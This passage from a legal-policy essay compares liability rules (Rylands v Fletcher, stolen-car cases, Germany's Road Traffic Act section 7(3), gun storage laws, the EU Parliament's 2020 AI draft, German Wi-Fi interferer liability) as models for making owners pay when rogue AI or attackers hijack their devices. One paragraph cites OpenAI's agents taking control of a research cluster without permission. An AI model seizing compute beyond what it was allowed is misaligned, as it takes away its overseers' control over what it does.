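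The rule has an exception for damage caused by a stranger's malicious act, which would defeat most claims over hijacked equipment. The exception comes from *Rickards v Lothian* (1913). Someone had blocked the waste pipe of a fourth-floor washbasin in a Melbourne building and turned the tap fully on. The water ruined schoolbooks belonging to a second-floor tenant, who sued the landlord for £156. The jury found that the flooding was malicious, but also that the landlord should have put a lead tray with its own drain under the basin.

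The trial judge found for the tenant, the Supreme Court of Victoria for the landlord, and the High Court of Australia for the tenant again. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, decided for the landlord. It held that an owner is not liable under *Rylands* for damage caused by a third party's wrongful act. The judges reasoned that otherwise a householder would have to pay for an explosion if a burglar broke in and left the gas on. They added that the strict rule covers only special uses of land that increase the danger to others, whereas running water was an ordinary, almost necessary part of town life.

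The landlord could still have been liable for negligence if he should have expected someone to block the pipe deliberately, but the tenant had no evidence of that. The lead tray did not help the tenant's case either, because it was a precaution against accidents, and anyone determined to flood the building could have blocked its drain as well.

In *Lothian v Rickards* (1911), which the Privy Council later overturned, the High Court of Australia reasoned that an owner must take precautions against an event that is likely to happen even without malice. This reasoning suits computers better than the washbasin in that case. For example, a limit on how much data a camera can send restrains a faulty camera and a hijacked one equally, provided the intruder cannot switch the limit off.

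The stranger's act is still a defence in England. According to *Estates Gazette*, a later case about a fire confirmed this and also held that victims cannot recover damages for death or personal injury under *Rylands*. The ambulance patients' families would therefore lose on both grounds. Since every hijacking involves a stranger, a statute based on Buterin's proposal would have to abolish the defence explicitly.

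### Keys left in cars

Stolen-car cases resemble hijacking more closely, because the thief uses the owner's machine and injures someone the owner has never met. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver in Washington, D.C. left a truck in a public alley with the key in the ignition, which broke a traffic ordinance. Someone drove it away and ran over the plaintiff. The federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. It reasoned that the ordinance existed partly to protect the public from people who tamper with unlocked vehicles. It also expected liability to make the streets safer by discouraging drivers from leaving keys in their vehicles.

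The Supreme Court of California took the opposite view in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), after a thief injured a motorcyclist. San Francisco also had an ordinance against leaving keys in cars, but it said that violations could not be used in civil lawsuits. Setting the ordinance aside, the court found that the car's owner owed the motorcyclist no duty. Justice Roger Traynor accepted that thieves might drive badly, but reasoned that lending a car also creates some risk of bad driving, and the law does not make lenders pay for every accident a borrower has. The cases about bulldozers and dealers' lots are exceptions to this ruling.

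English and Canadian courts have also mostly protected owners. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked outside a pub for about nine hours with the key inside. A thief took it and killed a cyclist, but the Court of Appeal held that the company owed her no duty. In *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers who had been drinking took an unlocked car from a garage in Ontario and crashed it, and the 15-year-old passenger suffered a severe brain injury. A jury put 37 per cent of the blame on the garage, but the Supreme Court of Canada overturned that finding. It accepted that the garage could have foreseen a theft, but found no evidence that it should have foreseen a thief driving dangerously and hurting someone.

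The Canadian reasoning gives less protection to the owner of a hijacked camera. Most car thieves want the car, and any injury is incidental, whereas someone who hijacks 50,000 cameras usually wants them for an attack. If a break-in is foreseeable, harm to others is therefore easier to foresee too. For a GPU cluster, this depends on what the intruder wants, since someone who only wants to mine cryptocurrency will mostly hurt the cluster's owner.

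These rulings show lawmakers that a specific duty in a statute or ordinance, such as removing the key, can decide a case, but only if the legislature lets victims rely on it. How far any of the rulings changed drivers' habits is unclear, because other things, such as better locks, also affect car theft.

### Section 7(3) of Germany's Road Traffic Act

German law starts from strict liability and relaxes it after a theft. Under section 7(1) of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle must compensate anyone whom its operation kills or injures, or whose property it damages. (The official translation uses "vehicle holder" for the keeper, who is usually the owner but may be someone leasing the vehicle.) Section 7(2) excuses the keeper only for force majeure, meaning an overwhelming outside event.

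Section 7(3) covers people who use a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and permission, and it has three parts:

- The unauthorised user is liable instead of the keeper.
- The keeper is liable as well if the keeper's fault made the use possible.
- The keeper cannot shift liability to the user if the user was employed to drive the vehicle or if the keeper had made it available to them.

If a thief breaks a car's steering lock, drives off and hits a pedestrian, only the thief owes damages. If the keeper left the key in the door, the pedestrian can claim from both the thief and the keeper. If a delivery driver takes the company van on a private trip and hits someone, the company remains strictly liable, even if it had forbidden such trips.

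That last provision would be useful for AI. OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's own research clusters without permission, but OpenAI had put them to work on its systems. A rule modelled on section 7(3) would treat them like the delivery driver, so OpenAI would be liable whatever precautions it had taken. Modal's customer had never given the agents access, so it would be liable only if its own carelessness had let them in.

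Under the German rule, the keeper's liability does not depend on the driver's motives. In BGH (2024), a man had deliberately driven a truck into a parked car as part of an insurance fraud. His mother was the truck's keeper. The Federal Court of Justice held that his intent did not end her liability as keeper or her insurer's duty to cover it. Under section 7(3), her liability would have ended if he had taken the truck without permission, but the lower court had not found that he did.

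Austria has a similar rule, and its courts have worked out what counts as fault. In a case where someone had used a duplicate key to open a locked compartment and get the car key, the Supreme Court, the OGH (1967), held that a keeper is liable only for omitting a precaution that was possible, reasonable and recognisably necessary, and only if the keeper had to anticipate unauthorised use. In 1974 the OGH described the standard as the strictest possible care, judged on the facts of each case, though a keeper need not carry the car keys at all times. In another decision, published on the legal website JUSLINE, the driver had taken the key out but left the doors unlocked. The court accepted that an ordinary ignition key was a weak barrier but held that removing it was enough because that was the customary precaution.

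German law also makes the keeper's liability easier to insure by capping it. Under the Road Traffic Act, the cap is normally €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. Both caps double when an automated driving function causes the damage. If the injury claims from one accident came to €20 million, the normal cap would leave each victim with a quarter of their claim under the Act, although other laws may entitle them to more. A crash victim can usually claim from the keeper, the driver and, directly, the liability insurer, according to a University of Augsburg teaching outline.

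If a lawmaker copied Section 7(3) for rogue AI, victims would get nothing when the owner had been careful. The section makes the thief liable instead of the keeper, and victims cannot sue a rogue AI.

### Guns

Firearms offer the best evidence of whether a duty to secure dangerous property saves lives. By January 2025, 35 US states and the District of Columbia had child-access prevention laws, also called safe-storage laws, which penalise people who leave guns where children could get them. The strictest impose criminal penalties for negligent storage even if no child touches the gun.

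The research organisation RAND (2026) has reviewed the effects of 18 types of gun policy in a series of reports. The fifth and last scheduled edition draws on 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first. It rates the evidence for each effect as supportive (the top rating), moderate, limited or inconclusive. According to Napoletano's summary, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026), storage laws have the strongest and most consistent effects of any policy in the review. There is supportive evidence that they reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among children and adolescents. These laws had already received a supportive rating in the 2020 edition, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023).

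For comparison, Napoletano reports moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, and only limited evidence that permit-to-purchase laws reduce homicides.

A supportive rating means that researchers can be fairly confident of an effect, but the effect may be small. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that from the fifth year after a state adopts a child-access law, its total firearm death rate is 6 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The 95 per cent interval runs from an 11 per cent reduction to no change. For firearm suicides at all ages, the estimate is a 2 per cent reduction, and the interval includes a small increase.

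It is less certain that the laws work by making owners lock up their guns. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,264 gun owners, nearly a third of whom kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. After adjusting for other differences between owners, it found no clear link between these laws in general and safer storage. Owners in the states with the strictest laws, however, were less likely to leave a loaded gun unlocked than owners in states without a law. A single survey cannot show that the laws caused this, because people who already lock up their guns may vote for strict laws.

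The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from laws that penalise unsafe storage. Napoletano reports the same pattern in the data on deaths, where the evidence is stronger for laws against negligent storage than for laws that only assign blame afterwards. This weakens the case for Buterin's rule, which would penalise an owner only after a catastrophe.

Lawsuits over stolen guns have had mixed results. In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), boys took a pistol from an unlocked pickup truck, and one of them died when it went off. The Supreme Court of Montana held that the owner had a duty to store the gun safely, but that the boys' own acts had broken the chain of causation. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), a man with a history of violence took a gun from a house in Massachusetts and killed a police officer. The state's highest court held that the homeowner owed a duty of care because she had allowed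 him free access to the house where the guns were. Both courts recognised a duty to strangers, and the decisive difference was how clearly the owner could have foreseen the danger.

In 2005, Congress gave people in lawful possession of a handgun immunity from lawsuits over its criminal or unlawful misuse by someone else. Under 18 U.S.C. 922(z)(3), the immunity applies if the other person took the handgun without permission and a secure storage or safety device had made it inoperable at the time. A trigger lock or a locked safe qualifies. The owner need not show that the device was good or that it would have been hard for a skilled thief to defeat. The immunity does not cover claims that the owner gave the gun to someone they should not have trusted, or that the owner broke a safety statute.

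The same law generally requires licensed dealers to supply such a device with every handgun they sell to the public, so buyers can qualify for the immunity from the first day. The immunity resembles the safe harbours that some lawmakers have written for cybersecurity, but it is simpler, because anybody can tell whether a gun is in a locked safe.

### The European Parliament's draft of 2020

One sentence in a draft regulation on AI may be the closest a legislature has come to Buterin's rule. The European Parliament adopted the draft in October 2020 in a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law on the subject. The draft was aimed at operators, meaning those who control the risk of an AI system and benefit from running it.

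For AI systems on a high-risk list, the operator would have been strictly liable and would have needed insurance. Liability was capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. For all other AI systems, an operator could avoid liability by proving that it had taken proper care, for example by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and installing every available update. But under Article 8(3), the operator would "nonetheless" have had to pay for harm caused by a third party who interfered with the system, if that third party was untraceable or had no money.

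Article 8(3), read literally, would have made even a careful operator pay for harm caused by a hacker who could not be found. Under section 7(3) of the German Act, by contrast, a careful keeper owes nothing even if the police never find the thief. The Parliament's approach puts the loss on the operator when the victim has nobody else to sue, which would nearly always be the case with rogue AI.

The draft covered AI systems that someone had tampered with, whereas Buterin has in mind any equipment that an AI takes over. The draft might have covered a hijacked delivery robot with an AI on board, but not a camera without one.

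The European Parliament's proposal never became law. The Commission's own proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, left out both strict liability and the clause about untraceable third parties. It would only have helped victims obtain evidence and prove fault. Some member states and companies objected even to this, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The rules applied to one camera

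The table applies these rules to the accounting firm's hijacked camera in two scenarios. In the first, the firm never changed the factory password. In the second, it did everything a reasonable owner would, but the attacker used a flaw nobody else knew about. The results are approximate because none of the rules was written for cameras.

| Rule | Who pays | Main excuse | Factory password | Secret flaw |
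|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous animals, England | Every keeper | Victim's own fault | Firm pays | Firm pays |
| Other animals, England | Keeper who knew of an unusual danger | Not knowing | Firm pays if it knew and the weakness was unusual | Firm owes nothing |
| *Rylands*, after the basin case | Occupier, for unusual and dangerous uses | A stranger did it | Firm owes nothing without negligence | Firm owes nothing |
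| Stolen cars, *Ross v. Hartman* | Thief, and owner who broke a safety law | No breach of the law | Firm pays if a law required a new password | Firm owes nothing |
| Stolen cars, *Richards* and *Topp* | Thief | No duty in ordinary cases | Firm owes nothing | Firm owes nothing |
| Stolen cars, Germany | Thief, and keeper at fault | Reasonable security | Firm pays | Firm owes nothing |
| Stolen handguns, US immunity | State law decides if the gun was unlocked | A lock or safe was in use | Depends on the state | Firm is immune |
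| AI systems, Parliament's draft | Operator, if the hacker is missing or has no money | Hacker can pay | Firm pays | Firm pays |

Only the rule for tigers and the Parliament's draft would make the firm pay for the secret flaw. They would compensate the most victims but would not make this camera more secure, because the firm had already done everything it reasonably could. The German rule gives the firm a reason to change the factory password, and it doesn't depend on a specific ordinance or on what the firm knew.

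### Where the comparisons fail

Unlike an open gun safe, a flaw in a router's software is invisible to the owner, who would not recognise it even in the code. The Austrian requirement that a precaution be recognisably necessary deals with this quite well. Changing a factory password meets the requirement if the instructions recommend it. Installing an update meets it if the device notifies its owner that one is available, but many routers don't. Fixing a secret flaw does not meet it, since nobody could have told the owner to do so.

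An AI worm can also exploit a flaw soon after the flaw is published. A household that checks its router once a year would be vulnerable for most of that year, yet a yearly check is hard to call careless when few people check their routers at all.

Owners of physical things also usually find out when they lose them. Someone whose car is stolen can see that it's gone and call the police before anyone gets hurt. The accounting firm has no such sign that its cameras have been hijacked. A duty to report theft would therefore be reasonable for guns but would achieve little for cameras, unless someone else told the owner about the break-in.

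A similar duty for computers may prevent less harm than the gun research suggests. Napoletano points out that denying someone access to a gun during a brief crisis saves lives. A child in the house often has no other gun within reach, so one lock can prevent a death, but an attacker who fails to get into one camera tries the next. Gun owners are also protecting their own children, whereas camera owners are protecting strangers, so the same duty would probably persuade fewer of them to act.

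Hijacked devices also differ from stolen cars in scale. A thief can drive one car at a time, and the German caps reflect the damage that one vehicle can do. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular camera can take over tens of thousands at once. If a statute applied a €5 million cap to each camera, 50,000 owners would together face up to €250 billion in liability for an attack to which each contributed very little.

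### A standard for each kind of equipment

Strict liability has one clear economic advantage over negligence because it makes owners consider whether to keep the equipment at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old camera causes $20 of expected harm to strangers each year even when its owner looks after it properly, and that it is worth $15 a year to the owner. Society would be better off without it. A careful owner would still keep the camera under negligence, because they would not have to pay for the harm, but would unplug it under strict liability, because they would expect to pay more in damages than the camera is worth to them.

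For owners with limited money, however, negligence can be the stronger incentive. The earlier precaution costs $5,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A firm with only $3 million can lose no more than that. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the firm's expected payment from $6,000 to $3,000 a year. That saves less than the $5,000 cost, so the firm does not buy it. Under negligence, the firm expects to pay $6,000 a year if it is careless and nothing if it takes the precaution, so it saves more than the precaution costs and buys it.

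In this example, strict liability works only on firms with more than $5 million, while negligence works on any firm with more than $2.5 million. Negligence has this advantage only if a careless firm pays for every break-in, including those the precaution would not have stopped. If the court could identify those break-ins and excuse the firm for them, the careless firm would expect to pay only $3,000, and negligence would work no better than strict liability. After a real intrusion, a court often could not tell whether the precaution would have stopped it.

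The German model is therefore better for household devices and small firms' equipment. The owner would pay only if their own fault made the hijacking possible, with fault limited to neglecting precautions that an ordinary person could recognise. A household would then owe nothing if its device was hijacked through a secret flaw. Home internet is also as ordinary today as running water was in 1913, so the judges' reluctance to impose strict liability for washbasins applies to routers too.

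The case for strict liability is stronger for large GPU clusters and for laboratories that can make dangerous DNA. Their operators chose an unusual risk, can afford specialists, and know far more than a victim could about what went wrong. They can also decide whether a dangerous machine needs a network connection. The Parliament's clause would suit these facilities better than the German one, because it protects victims when the intruder is an AI with no money. But strict liability would still need insurance or another source of money to pay victims.

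A legislature would have to specify which equipment is subject to strict liability. A general description such as "dangerous computers" would invite the litigation that English judges have complained about with horses and dogs. The Parliament's draft instead used a list that was to be reviewed regularly. Any list based on computing power would also need regular review as algorithms improve.

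## Germany's liability for open Wi-Fi and why it was abolished

Germany has already tried a fault-based duty for a household device, the Wi-Fi router. Until 2017, people who left their Wi-Fi open could face a court order and a legal bill if a stranger used it to share pirated music or films. The German parliament then abolished this liability in the hope that cafés and shops would offer more Wi-Fi.

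### Interferer liability and the factory password

The doctrine is called *Störerhaftung*, or interferer liability. *Dead Island* (2018), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), sets out its elements. An interferer is someone who is neither the infringer nor an accomplice, but whose deliberate act, such as switching on an unprotected router, helps to cause the infringement. Because that description could fit almost anyone, the court also requires a breach of duty. How much a person must check or protect depends on what can reasonably be expected of them.

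A copyright holder could get a court order requiring the interferer to prevent further infringements. The holder could also recover the cost of the warning letter (*Abmahnung*) that its lawyer had sent beforehand, but could not claim damages.

The court applied this to home Wi-Fi in May 2010. Someone had shared a song through a private owner's network, and the company that marketed the rights sued the owner (Schweda, 2010, *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the encryption was adequate for September 2006, when the song was shared, but the owner had kept the manufacturer's password. The court granted the order.

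The accounting firm made the same mistake with its camera. If interferer liability had covered the ambulance attack, the patients' families could have obtained a court order requiring the firm to change its password and made it pay for the warning letter, but they would have received no compensation for the deaths.

Private owners had to secure a router as soon as they began using it, with the encryption standard that was current when they bought it and an individual password that was long and secure enough. A business that offered Wi-Fi to customers had to add a password only after someone had told it about an infringement, because the court thought an earlier duty would burden such businesses too much. That infringement could involve a different song or film from the later one, since a password discourages every kind of misuse. Households therefore had the stricter duty, the reverse of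 what Heverly proposed for botnets.

### Half a million letters a year

In *Filesharing und Abmahnwesen*, Eggersdorfer (2021) collects estimates of how many warning letters were sent over file-sharing. The figures up to 2014 come from one private group that tracks the practice, and the 2017 figure comes from another.

| Year | Estimated warning letters |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 100,000 |
| 2009 | 450,000 |
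| 2010 | more than 575,000 |
| 2011 | 220,000 |
| 2012 | 110,000 |
| 2013 | 110,000 |
| 2014 | just under 75,000 |
| 2017 | just over 140,000 |

The apparent fall after 2010 may not be real. A Max Planck Institute surveyed about 5,300 people and found that 2 per cent had received a letter between July 2015 and July 2017, which implies about 500,000 recipients a year. Eggersdorfer finds the survey more credible than the private estimates. Even if the fall was real, it happened years before the repeal, so the repeal cannot explain it.

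Most letters went to family homes. They were profitable because German courts presumed that the owner of a connection was the infringer, and infringers, unlike interferers, owe damages. The presumption did not apply if the Wi-Fi was insecure or other people were allowed to use it, but the owner still had to explain who else might have been responsible. Before the repeal, an owner who avoided damages by showing that the network was open could still be liable as an interferer.

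Eggersdorfer found almost no judgments that relied on interferer liability, and he thinks it was mainly used as extra pressure to settle. After a 2013 law capped part of the lawyers' fees, a typical settlement offer was about €915. Fighting the case and losing at the first level of court would add roughly €700, when median take-home pay was a little over €2,000 a month. About 40 per cent of recipients paid without going to court. According to one practitioner's figures, only about 3 per cent of those who refused between 2009 and 2013 were sued.

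The letters were profitable. A leaked 2009 presentation advertised that a rights holder could earn as much from one infringer as from 150 legal sales. Demands from 2009 to 2014 totaled an estimated €1.1 billion.

### What happened to public hotspots

In 2014 the internet industry association eco counted around a million publicly accessible hotspots in Germany, but people could use only 15,000 of them without registering or identifying themselves (eco, 2014). The broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported that Germany was far behind its neighbours in free Wi-Fi and blamed the liability rule (Wright, 2014).

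The economics ministry used the smaller count, 1.87 hotspots per 10,000 people. HOTSPLOTS, a company that runs hotspots, objected in its press release *WLAN boomt* (2015) that the survey behind this figure had found 60 times as many, and added that having to log in did not put customers off. The company had an interest in saying so, but the two figures are compatible, because Germany had plenty of hotspots but very few that a passer-by could simply use.

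*Bedeutung und Entwicklungsperspektiven von öffentlichen WLAN-Netzen in Deutschland* (Queder, Angenendt and Wernick, 2017) describes liability as the biggest obstacle to cafés and small shops running their own hotspots. Café owners could easily install a router, but they usually could not judge the legal risk. Specialist companies offered to take on that risk, and this became one of their main selling points. They gave the hotspot an internet address registered to themselves, or sent its traffic through their own network, so that any warning letter went to them.

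Many owners probably overestimated the danger. Härting's submission to the Bundestag lists lower-court rulings in favour of hotels that used passwords, a landlord of holiday flats who did not, and an operator of Freifunk, a volunteer network that offers open Wi-Fi on principle. Eggersdorfer knew of hardly any warning letters about Freifunk, and there were no reported infringements on Berlin's free public hotspots. But even a café owner who expected to win in court would have had to hire a lawyer, whereas switching off the Wi-Fi cost nothing.

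The number of networks the rule closed is much harder to establish. Queder and colleagues compare three counts of German hotspots, which range from 46,009 to 4.8 million because they include different things, and none shows how the number changed over time. The number of hotspots also depends on telecoms companies, some of which use their customers' home routers to provide a second network for other subscribers. In France 66.5 per cent of fixed lines did this, compared with 15 per cent in Germany. Two months after the repeal took effect, Queder and colleagues forecast that more cafés would run their own Wi-Fi.

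### McFadden and the repeal

In its bill of November 2015, published by the Bundestag, the government predicted that legal certainty would lead to more Wi-Fi. The resulting amendment to the Telemedia Act, the law on online services, took effect in July 2016 and extended internet providers' protection from liability to anyone offering Wi-Fi. But German courts had never treated that protection as covering court orders or the cost of warning letters, so people offering Wi-Fi still faced the main risk.

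Seven weeks later, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided the case of Tobias McFadden, who ran a shop selling lighting and sound systems. He offered free Wi-Fi to attract customers, and in 2010 someone used it to share music illegally. The court's *Judgment in Case C-484/14* (2016) held that he was not liable for what users did, but that a national court could order him to protect the network with a password. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that users would have to identify themselves before receiving the password, since one given to anonymous users would deter nobody. The court ruled out monitoring what users sent, or closing the connection without first considering milder measures.

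McFadden belonged to the Pirate Party, which campaigns for an open internet. The party complained that the ruling would end password-free Wi-Fi in Europe, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WiFi Providers Can Be Forced To Require Passwords On Rightsholder Request* (2016). Under the ruling, a café could not owe damages, but it could still have to pay for a warning letter and start checking its customers' names.

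The Bundestag passed a second amendment on 30 June 2017, which took effect that October. It barred claims against access providers for damages, for orders to stop an infringement and for the costs of pursuing either. Talke (2017), in *Abschaffung der „Störerhaftung“ für Betreiber von freiem WLAN*, told libraries that they would now be liable only if they had contributed to the infringement through their own fault, but that rights holders could still demand blocks.

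The repeal came with this blocking claim because EU law requires member states to let copyright holders seek orders against intermediaries. A rights holder may ask for a block only if it has no other way to stop the infringement, and the block must be reasonable and proportionate. The government's examples were blocking a website, closing certain ports on the router (numbered channels that programs use) and limiting how much data users can transfer.

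### The 2018 ruling and the law today

The *Dead Island* case tested the new law. The defendant ran five public hotspots and two exit nodes, where traffic from Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, joins the ordinary internet. In January 2013 someone used his connection to share the video game *Dead Island*. The defendant had already received two warnings about infringements in 2011.

The BGH applied the old law to the warning letter and found that asking users not to do anything illegal had not been enough, so the defendant had to pay €651.80. But the court lifted the order against him because the 2017 amendment had removed the basis for it. It sent the case back so that the publisher could ask for a specific block instead. The court also extended the blocking claim to wired connections, which the amendment had not mentioned, because copyright holders would otherwise have had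 no remedy against providers of those connections, contrary to EU law.

The BGH also concluded that a court may still order a password if milder measures fail, and possibly a complete shutdown in an extreme case. The 2017 amendment prohibits public authorities from making Wi-Fi providers register users, require a password or shut down permanently. The upper house of parliament had asked the government to consider extending this ban to courts, but the government refused. As of March 2021, Eggersdorfer had found no judgment that imposed a block on the owner of a connection.

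Germany has since replaced the Telemedia Act with the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, which the Bundestag passed on 21 March 2024 and the upper house approved in April, according to parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2024). The blocking claim is now in section 8 of that law (CUII, *Empfehlung 02/2024*, 2024). The protection from liability comes from Article 4 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers connection providers who play a purely passive role. *Haftung für rechtswidriges Verhalten Dritter im Internet* (2024), legal guidance from Germany's research network DFN, notes that Article 4 still allows national courts to order a provider to stop an infringement. In DFN's view, an order based on interferer liability remains possible. The repeal therefore ended most of the financial risk to owners but did not make them immune from court orders.

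Article 4 could also limit a European version of Buterin's rule. An EU country probably could not make a café pay for an attack that a guest launched over its Wi-Fi. But Article 4 may not protect the accounting firm, because the firm was not offering the attacker a service.

### Warnings in France

In 2009, France required internet subscribers to ensure that nobody used their connection to infringe copyright. A public authority emails the subscriber a warning after the first infringement and sends a second by registered letter if there is another within six months. If it happens again within a year, the authority can refer the case to a prosecutor. The offence is gross negligence in securing the connection, punishable by a fine of up to €1,500.

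This is easier to prove than copyright infringement because the prosecutor does not have to show who was using the connection. It also gives careless subscribers two chances to fix the problem before they can be fined. The letters come from a public authority that gains nothing by sending them, so France avoided creating a business in warning letters like Germany's.

The scheme has outlasted the German rule. In March 2025 the media regulator Arcom, which now runs it, invited bids to host and operate the scheme's computer system, according to BOAMP's *Le marché a pour objet la fourniture d'une prestation d'hébergement et exploitation* (2025). But even a fall in repeat infringements would not show that the letters make routers more secure, because a household's legal problem can end when a teenager stops downloading films, even if nobody secures the router.

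Sharing home connections was also far more common in France than in Germany, even with the French duty to secure them. These shared networks are separate from the household's own, and most are open only to the telecoms company's customers. A duty to secure a connection therefore need not stop people from sharing it if the supplier provides a safe way to do so.

### Negligence claims in the United States

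American copyright holders tried to get a similar result through negligence law. AF Holdings, which owned the rights to a video, sued Josh Hatfield because an unknown person had allegedly used his unsecured home connection to download it. AF Holdings did not accuse Hatfield of downloading anything himself.

In *AF Holdings LLC v. Doe et al* (2012), the US District Court for the Northern District of California permanently dismissed the claim against Hatfield. He had only failed to act, and California law imposes no duty to protect a stranger without a special relationship. The claim also failed because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights. The judge thought Hatfield appeared to qualify for the federal immunity for providers of online services, but did not need to decide this.

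Balasubramani (2012), in *Court Says No Negligence Claim for Third Party Infringement via Open Wi-Fi*, notes that another court had rejected a similar claim in *Liberty Media v. Tabora*, also because of copyright law. According to UC Davis School of Law's *Analyzing Tech Regulation*, Cary Tabora shared an internet connection with a roommate who downloaded films illegally, and Liberty Media argued that Tabora had known and done nothing.

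The point about copyright law would not affect the ambulance patients' families, but the point about duty would, because the accounting firm could also argue that it had only failed to act. The families could reply that the firm's camera endangered lives, while Hatfield's router threatened only a company's royalties. One trial court's ruling does not settle whether owners have a duty, but it gives lawmakers another reason to put one in a statute.

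### Closing a camera and closing a café's Wi-Fi

The German rule made some owners lock their networks, give them up or pay someone else to run them. Whether this was a success depends on what the open networks were worth to other people.

Suppose a café earns an extra €100 a year by offering open Wi-Fi, its guests gain €300, and copyright holders lose €50. Society is €350 better off with the network. If the café has a one in five chance each year of receiving a bill for €652, about the amount in *Dead Island*, it expects to pay €130 a year and switches the Wi-Fi off. (The other numbers are invented.) One problem is that the expected bill is larger than the harm. But if the café earned only €40 from the network, even an accurate charge of €50 would lead it to switch the Wi-Fi off, because it does not receive the €300 that its guests gain. Lichtman and Posner noticed the same problem with internet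 providers that might drop risky subscribers.

Nobody outside the accounting firm and its contractors has a legitimate reason to log in to its camera, so a password doesn't deprive the public of anything. If the firm overreacts and unplugs the camera, it bears most of the loss itself. The main German objection to liability therefore does not apply to cameras, private routers or a company's internal servers. The German experience is even mildly encouraging, since it suggests that a modest bill can get small businesses to restrict access.

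The password standard would need changing. It was based on the encryption available when the owner bought the router, so an owner could meet it once and then forget about it. That was reasonable for keeping neighbours off the Wi-Fi, but it would do little against an AI worm that uses flaws discovered after the purchase.

Shared infrastructure is much more like the café, because much of the benefit goes to people who pay the operator little or nothing. A university may let outside researchers use its GPU cluster, and volunteers run Tor nodes and free servers for testing software. The possible bill after a catastrophe would also be far larger than €652, so a cautious operator might close the service even if the risk were tiny.

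Those who earn least from sharing would probably close first. Volunteers, unlike commercial cloud companies, cannot cover the cost of liability by raising prices. German cafés handed their hotspots to specialists for a similar reason. Moving computing to specialists may improve security, since they know more than café owners, but it would also concentrate computing among fewer operators, which is the opposite of what Buterin wants from d/acc.

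A lawmaker could avoid much of this by distinguishing guests from intruders. Someone who uses an open network as its owner intended has not hijacked it, even if they then commit a crime. The law could hold owners liable only when an intruder gets past the limits the operator has set, for example by taking administrator control of the university's cluster. The university would then have a reason to keep guests away from the controls, but not to turn them away. An AI that opened a guest account and ran its own jobs would fall outside the rule, so the university would still need a way to notice and stop dangerous jobs.

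The German letters also show that it matters who enforces a rule. If Knake's proposal made each owner liable for a fixed $500, an attack using 50,000 cameras could give rise to claims of up to $25 million, enough to attract law firms that care more about the number of owners than about the attack. A public authority that sends warnings first, as in France, has less reason to pursue households for money.

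## Setting a duty that households and small firms can meet

A duty to secure equipment changes behaviour only if owners can meet it. The owners of more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly TV set-top boxes, had almost no chance of doing so. Google says in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that it is highly confident the manufacturer, Videostrong, deliberately built in a backdoor called x.cpe and sold access to criminals. Criminals used the devices to fake views of online ads and to run residential proxies, services that route customers' traffic through other people's home connections. Google and its partners shut down the botnet's servers in late October 2026.

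The backdoor is still on the boxes. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) explains that deleting the app does not remove the backdoor, because it reinstalls itself from a protected part of the storage after a restart. The backdoor also switches off Android's built-in check for harmful apps. Owners cannot remove it themselves and may struggle to find out whether they have it, according to *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (The Hacker News, 2026). The security firm Synthient published a list of 182 model names, but a box with one of those names is not necessarily infected.

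Owners could do slightly more to avoid BADBOX 2.0, another botnet of Android devices. CGU (2025), a research page from Claremont Graduate University, lists three ways it spread. Some devices arrived with the backdoor already installed, others downloaded it from the attackers' server when they first started up, and some owners installed it themselves with an app from an unofficial shop. Only the owners who installed such an app could have avoided infection by using the device more carefully.

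The owner of an x.cpe box can still unplug it. A lawmaker could reasonably require that, but only after someone has told the owner about the backdoor. The owner would also lose a box that still plays films. A workable duty therefore depends on what owners can do, how quickly they can do it, and who tells them they need to.

### What owners manage by themselves

Between February 2022 and May 2024, 114,747 people, nearly all of them in Japan, used a free website that scans a user's internet connection for infected or vulnerable devices. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scan found no problem for 99 per cent of them. This result may understate how common problems are, because the scan detects only what is visible from the internet, and people who seek it out may be unusually careful. Common problems included known factory logins (154 cases) and outdated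 firmware, the device's built-in software (113 cases).

The website told 171 people that they had an infected device, and a later scan confirmed that 59 of them had fixed the problem. Later scans confirmed improvement for only 75 of the 417 people with vulnerable devices. The true figures are probably higher, since most people never returned for a valid second test.

The reasons people gave for doing nothing raise a difficulty for Buterin's argument. Sasaki and colleagues heard from 20 people with vulnerable devices who had not tried to fix them, and none thought the problem unimportant. Six did not know what to do. Six said a replacement would cost too much, and five of those had a device past its end of life, meaning the manufacturer no longer issued security updates. Four said the device was not theirs. The threat of a lawsuit gives people a reason to act, which these people already had.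 They lacked the knowledge, money or authority to do so. The threat might have more effect on the many owners who would never visit such a website.

### Clean-up trials in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe

Internet providers have tested the effects of warning customers. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that ran from November 2017 to April 2018, in which 123 customers of a European provider were randomly assigned to three groups. All had a device infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment. The provider quarantined one group, whose members could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page of instructions when they tried to browse. It emailed the instructions to the second group and sent the third nothing for two weeks. The table also includes the provider's business customers, who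 received no warning and were not randomly assigned.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
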